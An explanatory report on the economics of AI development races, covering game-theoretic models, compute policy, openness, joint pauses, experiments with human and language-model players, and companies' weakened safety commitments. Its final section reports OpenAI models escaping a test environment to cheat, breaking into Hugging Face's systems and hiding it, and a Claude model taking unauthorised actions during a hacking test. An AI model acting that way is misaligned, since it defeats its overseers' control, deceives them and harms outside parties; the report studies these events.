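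That doesn't guarantee they will slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms always race when risk is low. When risk is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader does better to wait for safety to catch up. At risk levels in between, either racing or waiting can last, and firms may be stuck in a race that both would rather leave. Unlike in Tan's model, greater danger encourages restraint, because a leader that pauses stops adding to the danger.

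Armstrong's teams also know exactly how dangerous it is to cut safety. If two fierce rivals with no knowledge of their capabilities instead thought each cut was only four fifths as dangerous as it is, they would lower their safety from 0.5 to 0.25, raising the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent. If they thought each cut was twice as dangerous as it is, they would take full precautions. But correct beliefs aren't enough to prevent a race, because rivalry can make a known risk worth taking, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) concludes.

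Another mistake is for a country to trust itself more than its rivals. Suppose that each country in Tan's example thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 45 per cent. They cannot both be right, but each believes that going first would cut the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 if *D* is 100 and 50 if *D* is 1,000. In the second case, a country would deploy even an AI that was otherwise worth nothing to it, to stop its rival from going first.

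Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, since it would mainly convince countries that *D* is large. But the disaster might also convince them that AI is less likely to be safe. If both countries lowered *π* from 0.5 to 0.25, the prize would have to be worth 40 rather than 20 before either wanted to go first.

### When safety sells

The models of Armstrong and Tan leave out customers, who may prefer a safer product. When a moderator asked Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei whether safety conflicts with revenue, she said, "It's actually really good for business to be safe" (The Stanford Daily, *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers, but suggests that her brother Dario's constant talk of danger may also be part of the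 company's problem.

Suppose extra sales make up for half the ground a team loses by being safe, perhaps because they pay for more compute. In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest *c* − *s*/2 would then win, which has the same effect as doubling *µ*. With two teams and *e* = 1, the risks become 0, 33 and 42 per cent instead of 50, 67 and 67. With five teams, they are still 60, 67 and 67 per cent. Better sales lower the risk, but many fierce rivals would still cut safety.

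If sales fully made up for the progress teams lost by taking precautions, every team would take full precautions. Adding teams, increasing enmity or revealing capabilities would then no longer raise the risk, because cutting safety would not help anyone win. The suicide region could also disappear if customers waited for a safer product and the second country won a large enough share of the prize.

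Competition can even push companies to spend more on safety than they would like as a group. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that buy the same AI model and build competing products with it, such as travel agencies with chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others, so each raises safety above the level that would maximise their combined profit. By Tsoy's formulas, five firms with moderately similar products would choose about 1.5 times that level if doubling the safety data halved the accidents.

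However, the company that supplies the model may spend too little on safety, because its safety work helps every agency but its fees recover only part of that benefit. Competition also lowers the agencies' profits, which can leave them less to invest. Tsoy deals with everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that AI spread first in uses such as chat and short pieces of code, where people could check results in seconds. They expect an advantage for companies that can prove their AI is reliable. But where checking is too expensive, they think companies will find it profitable to deploy AI unchecked and leave others to bear the risk.

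Even customers who want a safe product may not want to wait for it. Daniela Amodei acknowledged this after Anthropic delayed its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) accepts that safer systems tend to be worth more, but argues that competition can still make companies invest less in safety than they otherwise would.

Protection against catastrophic risk is especially hard to sell. If a travel agency drops a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, its customers benefit. But buying from the most careful laboratory would not protect it from a catastrophe caused by a careless one, so the agency has little reason to pay extra for that kind of safety.

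## What makes a race more or less dangerous?

If customers won't pay for protection against a catastrophe, the danger of a race depends largely on how many companies take part, how much they can spend, what they know about one another, and whether anything can make all of them slow down.

### More rivals, and richer ones

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety makes its AGI less likely to end in disaster. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

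With enough firms, the danger becomes so great that each one would expect to lose by building AGI, yet they all keep racing because a disaster would hurt them even if they quit. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, "whether they're in the market or not, they're affected anyway." Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a disaster costs every firm 100, and five equal firms are racing with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The winner's expected payoff is −20, while a firm that quits as the others carry on can expect −60. Staying in the race gives that firm a one-in-five chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff to −52.

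This is like Tan's suicide region, except that here the number of rivals pushes firms into it. "Critical market size" is Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' term for the point where it begins. In the made-up example, staying is better only if quitting doesn't change what the others do. If the remaining four firms felt less pressure and the risk fell to 50 per cent, quitting would give −50, slightly better than staying.

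Whether extra resources help depends on the same cutoff. Giving every firm more chips always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, it also makes a disaster less likely, because firms can increase both safety and speed. Above that size, it makes a disaster more likely. Rationing chips could therefore be a mistake in an industry of two or three firms but sensible in a crowded one, and a regulator would have to know whether the industry was above or below the critical size. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

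Gan also finds that adding laboratories makes a race more dangerous, even though each new one in his model brings its own compute instead of taking a share of the others'. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. But having fewer laboratories would also give each one more power, which people who want AI to be widely held are trying to avoid.

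A government could instead enter the race with its own project that put safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help in some circumstances, partly because private competitors become more cautious. Armstrong's model suggests one reason. A team usually gains less by beating a careful rival than by beating a careless one, because the careful rival's AI would probably have worked. The benefit depends on the public project staying careful. Hegseth thinks that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, and a public project run that way would be one more fast competitor. It would also give the government a frontier model that no company could withhold.

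### The price of computing power

Governments can also change the price of compute by taxing or subsidising it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that when developers are evenly matched, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Suppose that halving a developer's compute halves its AI's performance but lowers safety by only 30 per cent. A tax would then produce AI that was weaker but safer relative to its performance. If safety fell by more than performance, the tax would do harm.

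A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, presumably because nobody can then threaten its lead. Smaller subsidies are harder to get right. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the more productive developer is often better than helping its rivals. Helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than the others usually works too, but helping one that takes it only somewhat more seriously often makes everyone less safe. A likely reason is that a modest subsidy can bring a careful developer level with its rival, which gives both more to gain by neglecting safety. A government could therefore increase the danger by backing the laboratory with the best reputation for safety.

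### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest performance always wins, even if it is only slightly ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have performance *k*₁ and *k*₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first state's chance of winning is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

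The race's decisiveness, *m*, is how much a lead counts. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6, and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then gives a state a much better chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues build a similar effect into their model. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5 if technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale), but by only 1.16 if it is high (1).

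Learning how capable a rival is can raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In an example with strong enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public raises the risk only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, it lowers the risk, because even close rivals can't gain much by cutting safety. Whether AI companies should publish their internal test results therefore depends partly on how much a small lead is worth. People who disagree about whether a state should race at all are divided over the same question.

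Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of these effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up, but he offered no proof of how far ahead he was. American officials believed they were behind and hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik did prove that the Soviet Union was ahead in space, but only by a little, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

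The examples fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it. The missile and satellite cases also show states speeding up more clearly than they show anyone skipping precautions. The effect of a wide gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a lagging state holds back from using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile, but a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

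In the model so far, only the winner's carelessness affects the risk, but laboratories that are behind also train and release AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to include them. In the earlier example, two fierce rivals that knew nothing about their capabilities both chose a safety level of 0.5. If each rival's precautions count equally towards the overall risk, its own precautions do half as much good. Both rivals then choose 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

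### How much would a common rule slow the race?

In Gan's example, one rule for all three laboratories stretched the race from 18 months to 69, because of what each laboratory gains and loses by slowing down. Each laboratory puts a fixed 5 per cent of its compute into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. Compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that slows down has more of it when it reaches the later stages. Cutting capability research from 50 to 25 per cent of compute therefore delays the final stage only from 18 months to 22.

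The danger comes partly from using a powerful AI and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both. In Gan's example, a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, so delay is valuable. But a laboratory that waits is less likely to win the commercial prize. If three laboratories were level, each would have a 33 per cent chance of winning, and a one-year lead over the other two would raise that to 55 per cent.

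To see how these forces combine, consider whether to accept one more month of delay. For the industry as a whole, waiting costs only the interest on later profits, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent a month. A common rule would therefore add a month whenever it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.25 per cent. (Total hazard is the monthly risk added up over the whole period.)

A laboratory deciding alone sets a much higher hurdle. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so a month of delay has to remove three times as much hazard, or 0.75 per cent. It also loses ground in the contest for the prize. With *N* laboratories, its hurdle is

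*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly interest rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start matters and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the contest adds 7.5 per cent. The total is 8.25 per cent, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

The racing laboratories therefore put half their compute into capability research. A common rule would cut that share to 0.06 per cent, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 6 per cent. If the rule also made them spend a quarter of their compute on safety, the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent.

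The figures for the race's speed and danger come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. If the danger at full speed were 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 per cent. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the improvement from 75 per cent.

Substantial research could continue even with a research share of 0.06 per cent. After 69 months of doubling, each laboratory would have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, so 0.06 per cent of it would be more than its entire original stock. Gan assumes that this growth continues whatever the laboratories do, but investors might stop paying for so many chips if the models hardly improved. Governments might also not accept such a long wait. If the rule could delay the final stage by only a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

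### One careful laboratory, or an audit

If one of Gan's three laboratories adopted the 0.06 per cent share on its own, its rivals would slow down a little, from 50 per cent to 35, but would still race each other and add to the danger. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction expected if all three adopted the share.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments. In their model, if one company can convince the others that it will go slowly, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would keep without winning, but speed up if it is worth less. In either model, a promise helps only if rivals believe it. A pledge by all three laboratories to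 keep to the common pace would not be believable without enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore doesn't expect it to slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from finishing early. Audits could make laboratories spend more on safety, but they might use the extra protection to go faster. When Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, capability research rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent.

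That is slightly better than one laboratory nearly stopping its research, so an audit that raised safety spending could be well worthwhile. The model probably also exaggerates how much laboratories would speed up. If 25 per cent of compute goes to safety and 75 per cent to research, none is left for customers. Laboratories in Gan's model lose nothing by this, because the model leaves out revenue from customers, but real laboratories need that revenue to pay for their chips.

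Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. A quarter more knowledge from each month of it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if laboratories kept to their old speed. But they would respond by speeding up, putting 61 per cent of their compute into research, and the chance would be 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tries, speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit.

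### Does openness speed a race up or slow it down?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warned that publishing code and research would make the race tighter. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can stay close to the front. Suppose an AI needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but in a close race the delay would hand the lead to whoever was least careful. A safety method that makes the AI slower or less capable creates the same problem.

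Bostrom also thought openness would leave less time to prepare. Safety researchers already publish much of their work, so a general move towards openness would help capability research more than safety research. He did think openness would make a small group less likely to keep AI's benefits for itself, and he favoured openness about safety methods and goals. But if everyone had the same algorithms, computing power could become decisive, which favours those who are already rich and powerful, as Sutskever suggested in his remark about hardware.

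Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about speed. If every laboratory publishes each discovery immediately, they all work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead, so going faster no longer helps any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research also advances them all together, so it has to weigh the whole danger against the whole benefit. In the model, they slow to the same 69-month pace as under a common rule, without anyone enforcing it.

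Dean Ball, an architect of the Trump administration's AI strategy who now works at OpenAI, also thinks openness slows AI down, but he considers this a reason against it. Chizhik (2026) reports in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* that Ball made this argument about open-weight models in July 2026, just after a cheap Chinese model reached the top of a difficult coding test. The worry is that a company that can't keep the profits from a discovery has less reason to pay for it, an idea Bostrom traces to the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

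A week later, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued the opposite. It compares open-weight models to open-source software, which gave generations of engineers a shared foundation to build on. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, and notes that OpenAI signed later. Both sides have commercial interests. OpenAI sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed.

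Bostrom thought the effect of openness on investment was unclear. A rule that made everyone more open could reduce spending on research, but it would also save laboratories from repeating each other's work. Companies would still have some reason to invest, because copying takes time and an inventor can profit in the meantime. He thought one developer's decision to publish was more likely to speed progress than a rule for everyone, since it would leave other developers' incentives mostly intact.

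Bostrom and Gan disagree in large part because they make different assumptions about sharing. Gan's result requires every laboratory to publish everything at once, and he names three ways real releases fall short of that.

- **Delay.** A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. By Gan's formula, a three-month lead over two level rivals would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 38.5 per cent, so part of the contest returns.
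- **Partial secrecy.** If a laboratory can add a private discovery to what everyone has published, it can still win. This is the case that worried Bostrom, because the shared knowledge brings many developers within one discovery of the finish.
- **Foreign rivals.** Laboratories in one country might share everything while those in another read it and publish nothing. Gan leaves these rivals out of his model.

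Publishing a model's weights can reduce the prize for being ahead without ending the contest, because it gives rivals neither the full recipe behind the model nor the compute to train the next one. In Gan's example, halving the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain has much the same effect as making the contest half as decisive. Research falls from 50 to about 8 per cent of their compute, and the danger falls with it. The lost investment that Ball complains about is what makes the race safer.

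But the same release can help rivals catch up, which tightens the race in the way Bostrom feared. The open-weight models of 2026 are much closer to Bostrom's assumptions than to Gan's ideal. The best ones trail the leading models by months, the leading laboratories keep their methods and some of their models secret, and most of the publishers are Chinese companies competing with American ones, so openness doesn't end the race. Whether it makes the race safer depends on whether it reduces the leaders' profits more than their lead, and nobody has measured the two effects together.

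### When can rivals keep a joint pause?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that it would be "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that can each stop developing AI but can't restart.

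Suppose, in this model, that another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2 per cent if its rival stood still. The firm will continue while the month's risk of disaster is below 2 per cent. If both firms develop for another month, however, much of the gain cancels out, and each might be only 0.5 per cent better off. Both would prefer to stop together once the monthly risk reached 0.5 per cent, but competition can keep them developing until it reaches 2 per cent.

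They do stop there if each can see at once when the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. In a version of the model where both firms would like to stop immediately, they always race to disaster if trust is low. If trust is moderate, they may stop or race, and if it is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

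Faster detection doesn't always help, though. A firm that can quickly tell when its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore prevent an early stop, because both firms wait. Much faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, assumes that firms can change speed at any time and that the danger comes from getting ahead of safety research. In the previous section's example, where safety advances half as fast as the firms can, slowing together was worthwhile once the risk of disaster exceeded about 2.5 per cent a year. The risk must be higher before a firm will slow alone. Suppose each firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 15 per cent, which leaves the 5 per cent growth in that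 example. A firm that slows to the pace of safety research while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its own 20 per cent, so it will slow only if the risk exceeds 10 per cent a year.

Between 2.5 and 10 per cent, the firms can therefore end up either racing or keeping pace with safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can sustain the slower pace by threatening, as in RAND's model, to race forever if the other breaks away. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But if real firms followed it, a single false alarm could end their restraint for good.

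Faster safety research makes cooperation easier here. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of the firms' top speed instead of half, the two thresholds would fall to 1 and 4 per cent, because firms would give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. Gan's laboratories used better safety research partly to go faster, but firms that have agreed to keep pace with safety can speed up as it does without adding to the danger.

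An agreement is also more likely to work if it starts before a period of rapid progress. If AI is already far more advanced than safety research can handle, the leader would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and the danger would continue during the wait. The leader may then do better to keep racing, so the agreement can fail.

Hidden progress is a more immediate problem. A firm that can develop a model in secret can break the agreement, build a lead and keep much of it even after its rival responds. In the example above, if racing carries a risk of 3 per cent a year and firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the agreement holds only if models stay hidden for less than about 11 months. At a risk of 5 per cent, the limit is almost five years, because breaking the agreement is more dangerous. But if everything in the 3 per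 cent example happened ten times as fast, including the growth in profits and the danger, the limit would be about one month.

AI companies' profits can change much faster than in the first version of that example, and in 2026 the leading laboratories were using unreleased models internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside each company and report on its progress before release. This would shorten the time in which a company could cheat unnoticed. American and Chinese laboratories could keep a joint pace this way only if each side let in an evaluator that the other trusted.

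## Have people and companies cut safety when competing?

The models of racing assume that rivals calculate their interests correctly, but real people often don't. Researchers have watched people play a race game for money, where they could see every choice but the stakes were tiny. AI companies compete for enormous stakes, but outsiders see few of their choices and often have only the company's own explanation for them.

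### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Players also earned more in that round by choosing Unsafe, whatever their rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so players didn't know when the race would end.

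The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. However, each Unsafe choice added to a player's own risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half of that. Players who came second faced no risk of a setback.

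The table shows how many points a player could expect from a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe.

| Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds, but with these payoffs that doesn't show they were reckless. One Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, and even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, it added only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so it was well worth taking. Armstrong's teams cut safety for the same reason, since a small cut can decide a close race.

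Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players followed their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent.

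The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from that of their past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

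A bigger limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased Unsafe choices. Domingos and Han acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they found the patterns involving rivals only after their own predictions had failed, so another team should test those patterns on new participants. Earlier experiments on contests, which they review, do support the general idea. People often take more risk when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize.

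### Can such a small game stand for a laboratory?

Participants earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5. Some people who would be careful with a company will gamble with £2 for fun, while others might take far greater risks for a fortune. The small stakes could therefore make the game look more or less dangerous than a real race.

An AI laboratory also makes decisions differently from the players. Safety staff and lawyers can object to a launch, customers can complain, and a regulator may ask questions afterwards. The players could see their accumulated risk on the screen, whereas an executive who skips a test might not find out for months whether it mattered.

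The most important difference is that a setback in the game harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most models of AI races centre on a shared danger. People might take even more risk if the harm fell on others, or they might take less because they didn't want to hurt anyone.

The finding that people respond to a rival's last move is the most likely to apply to AI companies, because they watch one another closely. A laboratory that sees another release a model after a week of testing may decide that a week is enough. The experiment makes this plausible, but it can't show how often it happens.

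### When language models play

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to AI models. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

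Human players used a wide range of strategies, while most models stuck to a few, a difference these averages don't show. GPT-5-nano opened cautiously in almost every race.

The choices also depended on how the researchers described the situation. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the model chose Unsafe more often when it was leading (63 per cent) than when it was last (50 per cent).

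A model can also make a sensible-looking move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older Chinese model, about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. The larger models may have understood much more, but their choices alone can't prove it.

This makes the experiment poor evidence about how people or companies behave. The experiment would matter more if AI companies let AI systems decide how fast to develop their successors, because the choice of model, or even one sentence in its instructions, might then change how much risk a company took.

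### Less time for testing

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, it tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week, according to employees who spoke to the Washington Post. They said the company had already set the launch date, which was the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

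In an April 2025 Financial Times report, staff and outside testers said OpenAI was giving them days to examine new models, where they had once had months. They blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with competitors. Some had less than a week to test o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it did its testing in a relatively short time.

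OpenAI instead said that automated tests had made its work more efficient, and that it still tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both explanations could be partly true. A computer can put more questions to a model in an afternoon than a team of people could in a month, so fewer days do not necessarily mean less testing. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. If testers need time to think of new ways to misuse a model, automation can't fully make up for a shorter testing period.

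Other companies were also slow to show that they had tested their models. Google published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025, although it called the release experimental. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. A company that reports late may still have run the tests, but outsiders can't check that before people start using the model.

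### Promises that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous AI abilities. In a new clause, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the dangers had really changed and announce publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its standards, but it doesn't show that the company has done so.

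Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote competition into their safety policies before OpenAI did. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

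These clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk and share its weakness. If every company compares itself with the least careful one, standards can fall a little at a time. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI would lower its safeguards in response, but the rival might then lower its own further.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. By 2024 the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable. The main promise applied regardless of what rivals did, although a footnote allowed an exception.

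The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If it were behind or level with its rivals, it could keep going. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, a published plan for improving safety, and some outside review.

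*‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. Former and current staff have treated the change as important. The article covers the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

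Anthropic is the clearest case of a company citing competition when it weakened a safety commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals, saying that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

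A weaker promise isn't the same as weaker safety, though. Six months later, Anthropic paused training without any pledge that required it to.

### How much goes to safety?

The share of staff and compute that companies devote to safety should be good evidence of whether competition leads them to cut safety work, but the public figures are scattered and measure different things.

In July 2023, OpenAI made the most specific commitment, saying it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received that much. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had just resigned, saying his team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its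 work into other groups.

A separate 20 per cent figure from OpenAI is for monitoring. In August 2026 the company estimated that its new system, which looks for dangerous behaviour by its models, used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If that work took a third of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would take about 7 per cent of the total. That is a substantial amount of computing power, but it excludes research into making models safer.

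Anthropic said that from April 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security work. It is hard to judge the company's priorities from that number without knowing its total staff. Competition may also encourage spending on security even when it discourages other safety work. Outsiders can't tell whether safety's share of these companies' resources has risen or fallen without comparable figures from before and after rivals caught up.

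### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test, several OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment to cheat on their tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and hid what they were doing. A few weeks later, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

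OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) confirms that the company slowed down. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company says the security work came at "great cost" and delayed its research.

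Sam Altman presented the pause as part of a lasting change. In a post that SmarterX quotes, he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, and that he expected confidence in safety "to increasingly set the pace of AI progress." OpenAI has since released Astra.

Anthropic announced a similar pause about two weeks after OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model initially believed it was in a simulation, and continued to believe this even after seeing signs that it was connected to the real internet.

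These pauses count against the claim that competition always overrides safety. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and each lost weeks in which the other might have overtaken it. Neither publicly made its pause conditional on the other's. Fudenberg and Koh's models predict this behavior from a leader once the danger becomes high enough.

But both companies acted only after they had lost control of a model. Breaking into another firm's servers can bring lawsuits and frighten customers, so much of the harm from a second incident would have fallen on OpenAI. A company may be quick to guard against that kind of accident and still neglect dangers that fall mainly on others. The pauses also overlapped, so they don't show whether either company would have held back for long while its rival raced.

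Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Nolan observes that the two companies seemed to be competing over which was more serious about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Rivalry can therefore push companies towards caution for a while, particularly after a widely known accident.

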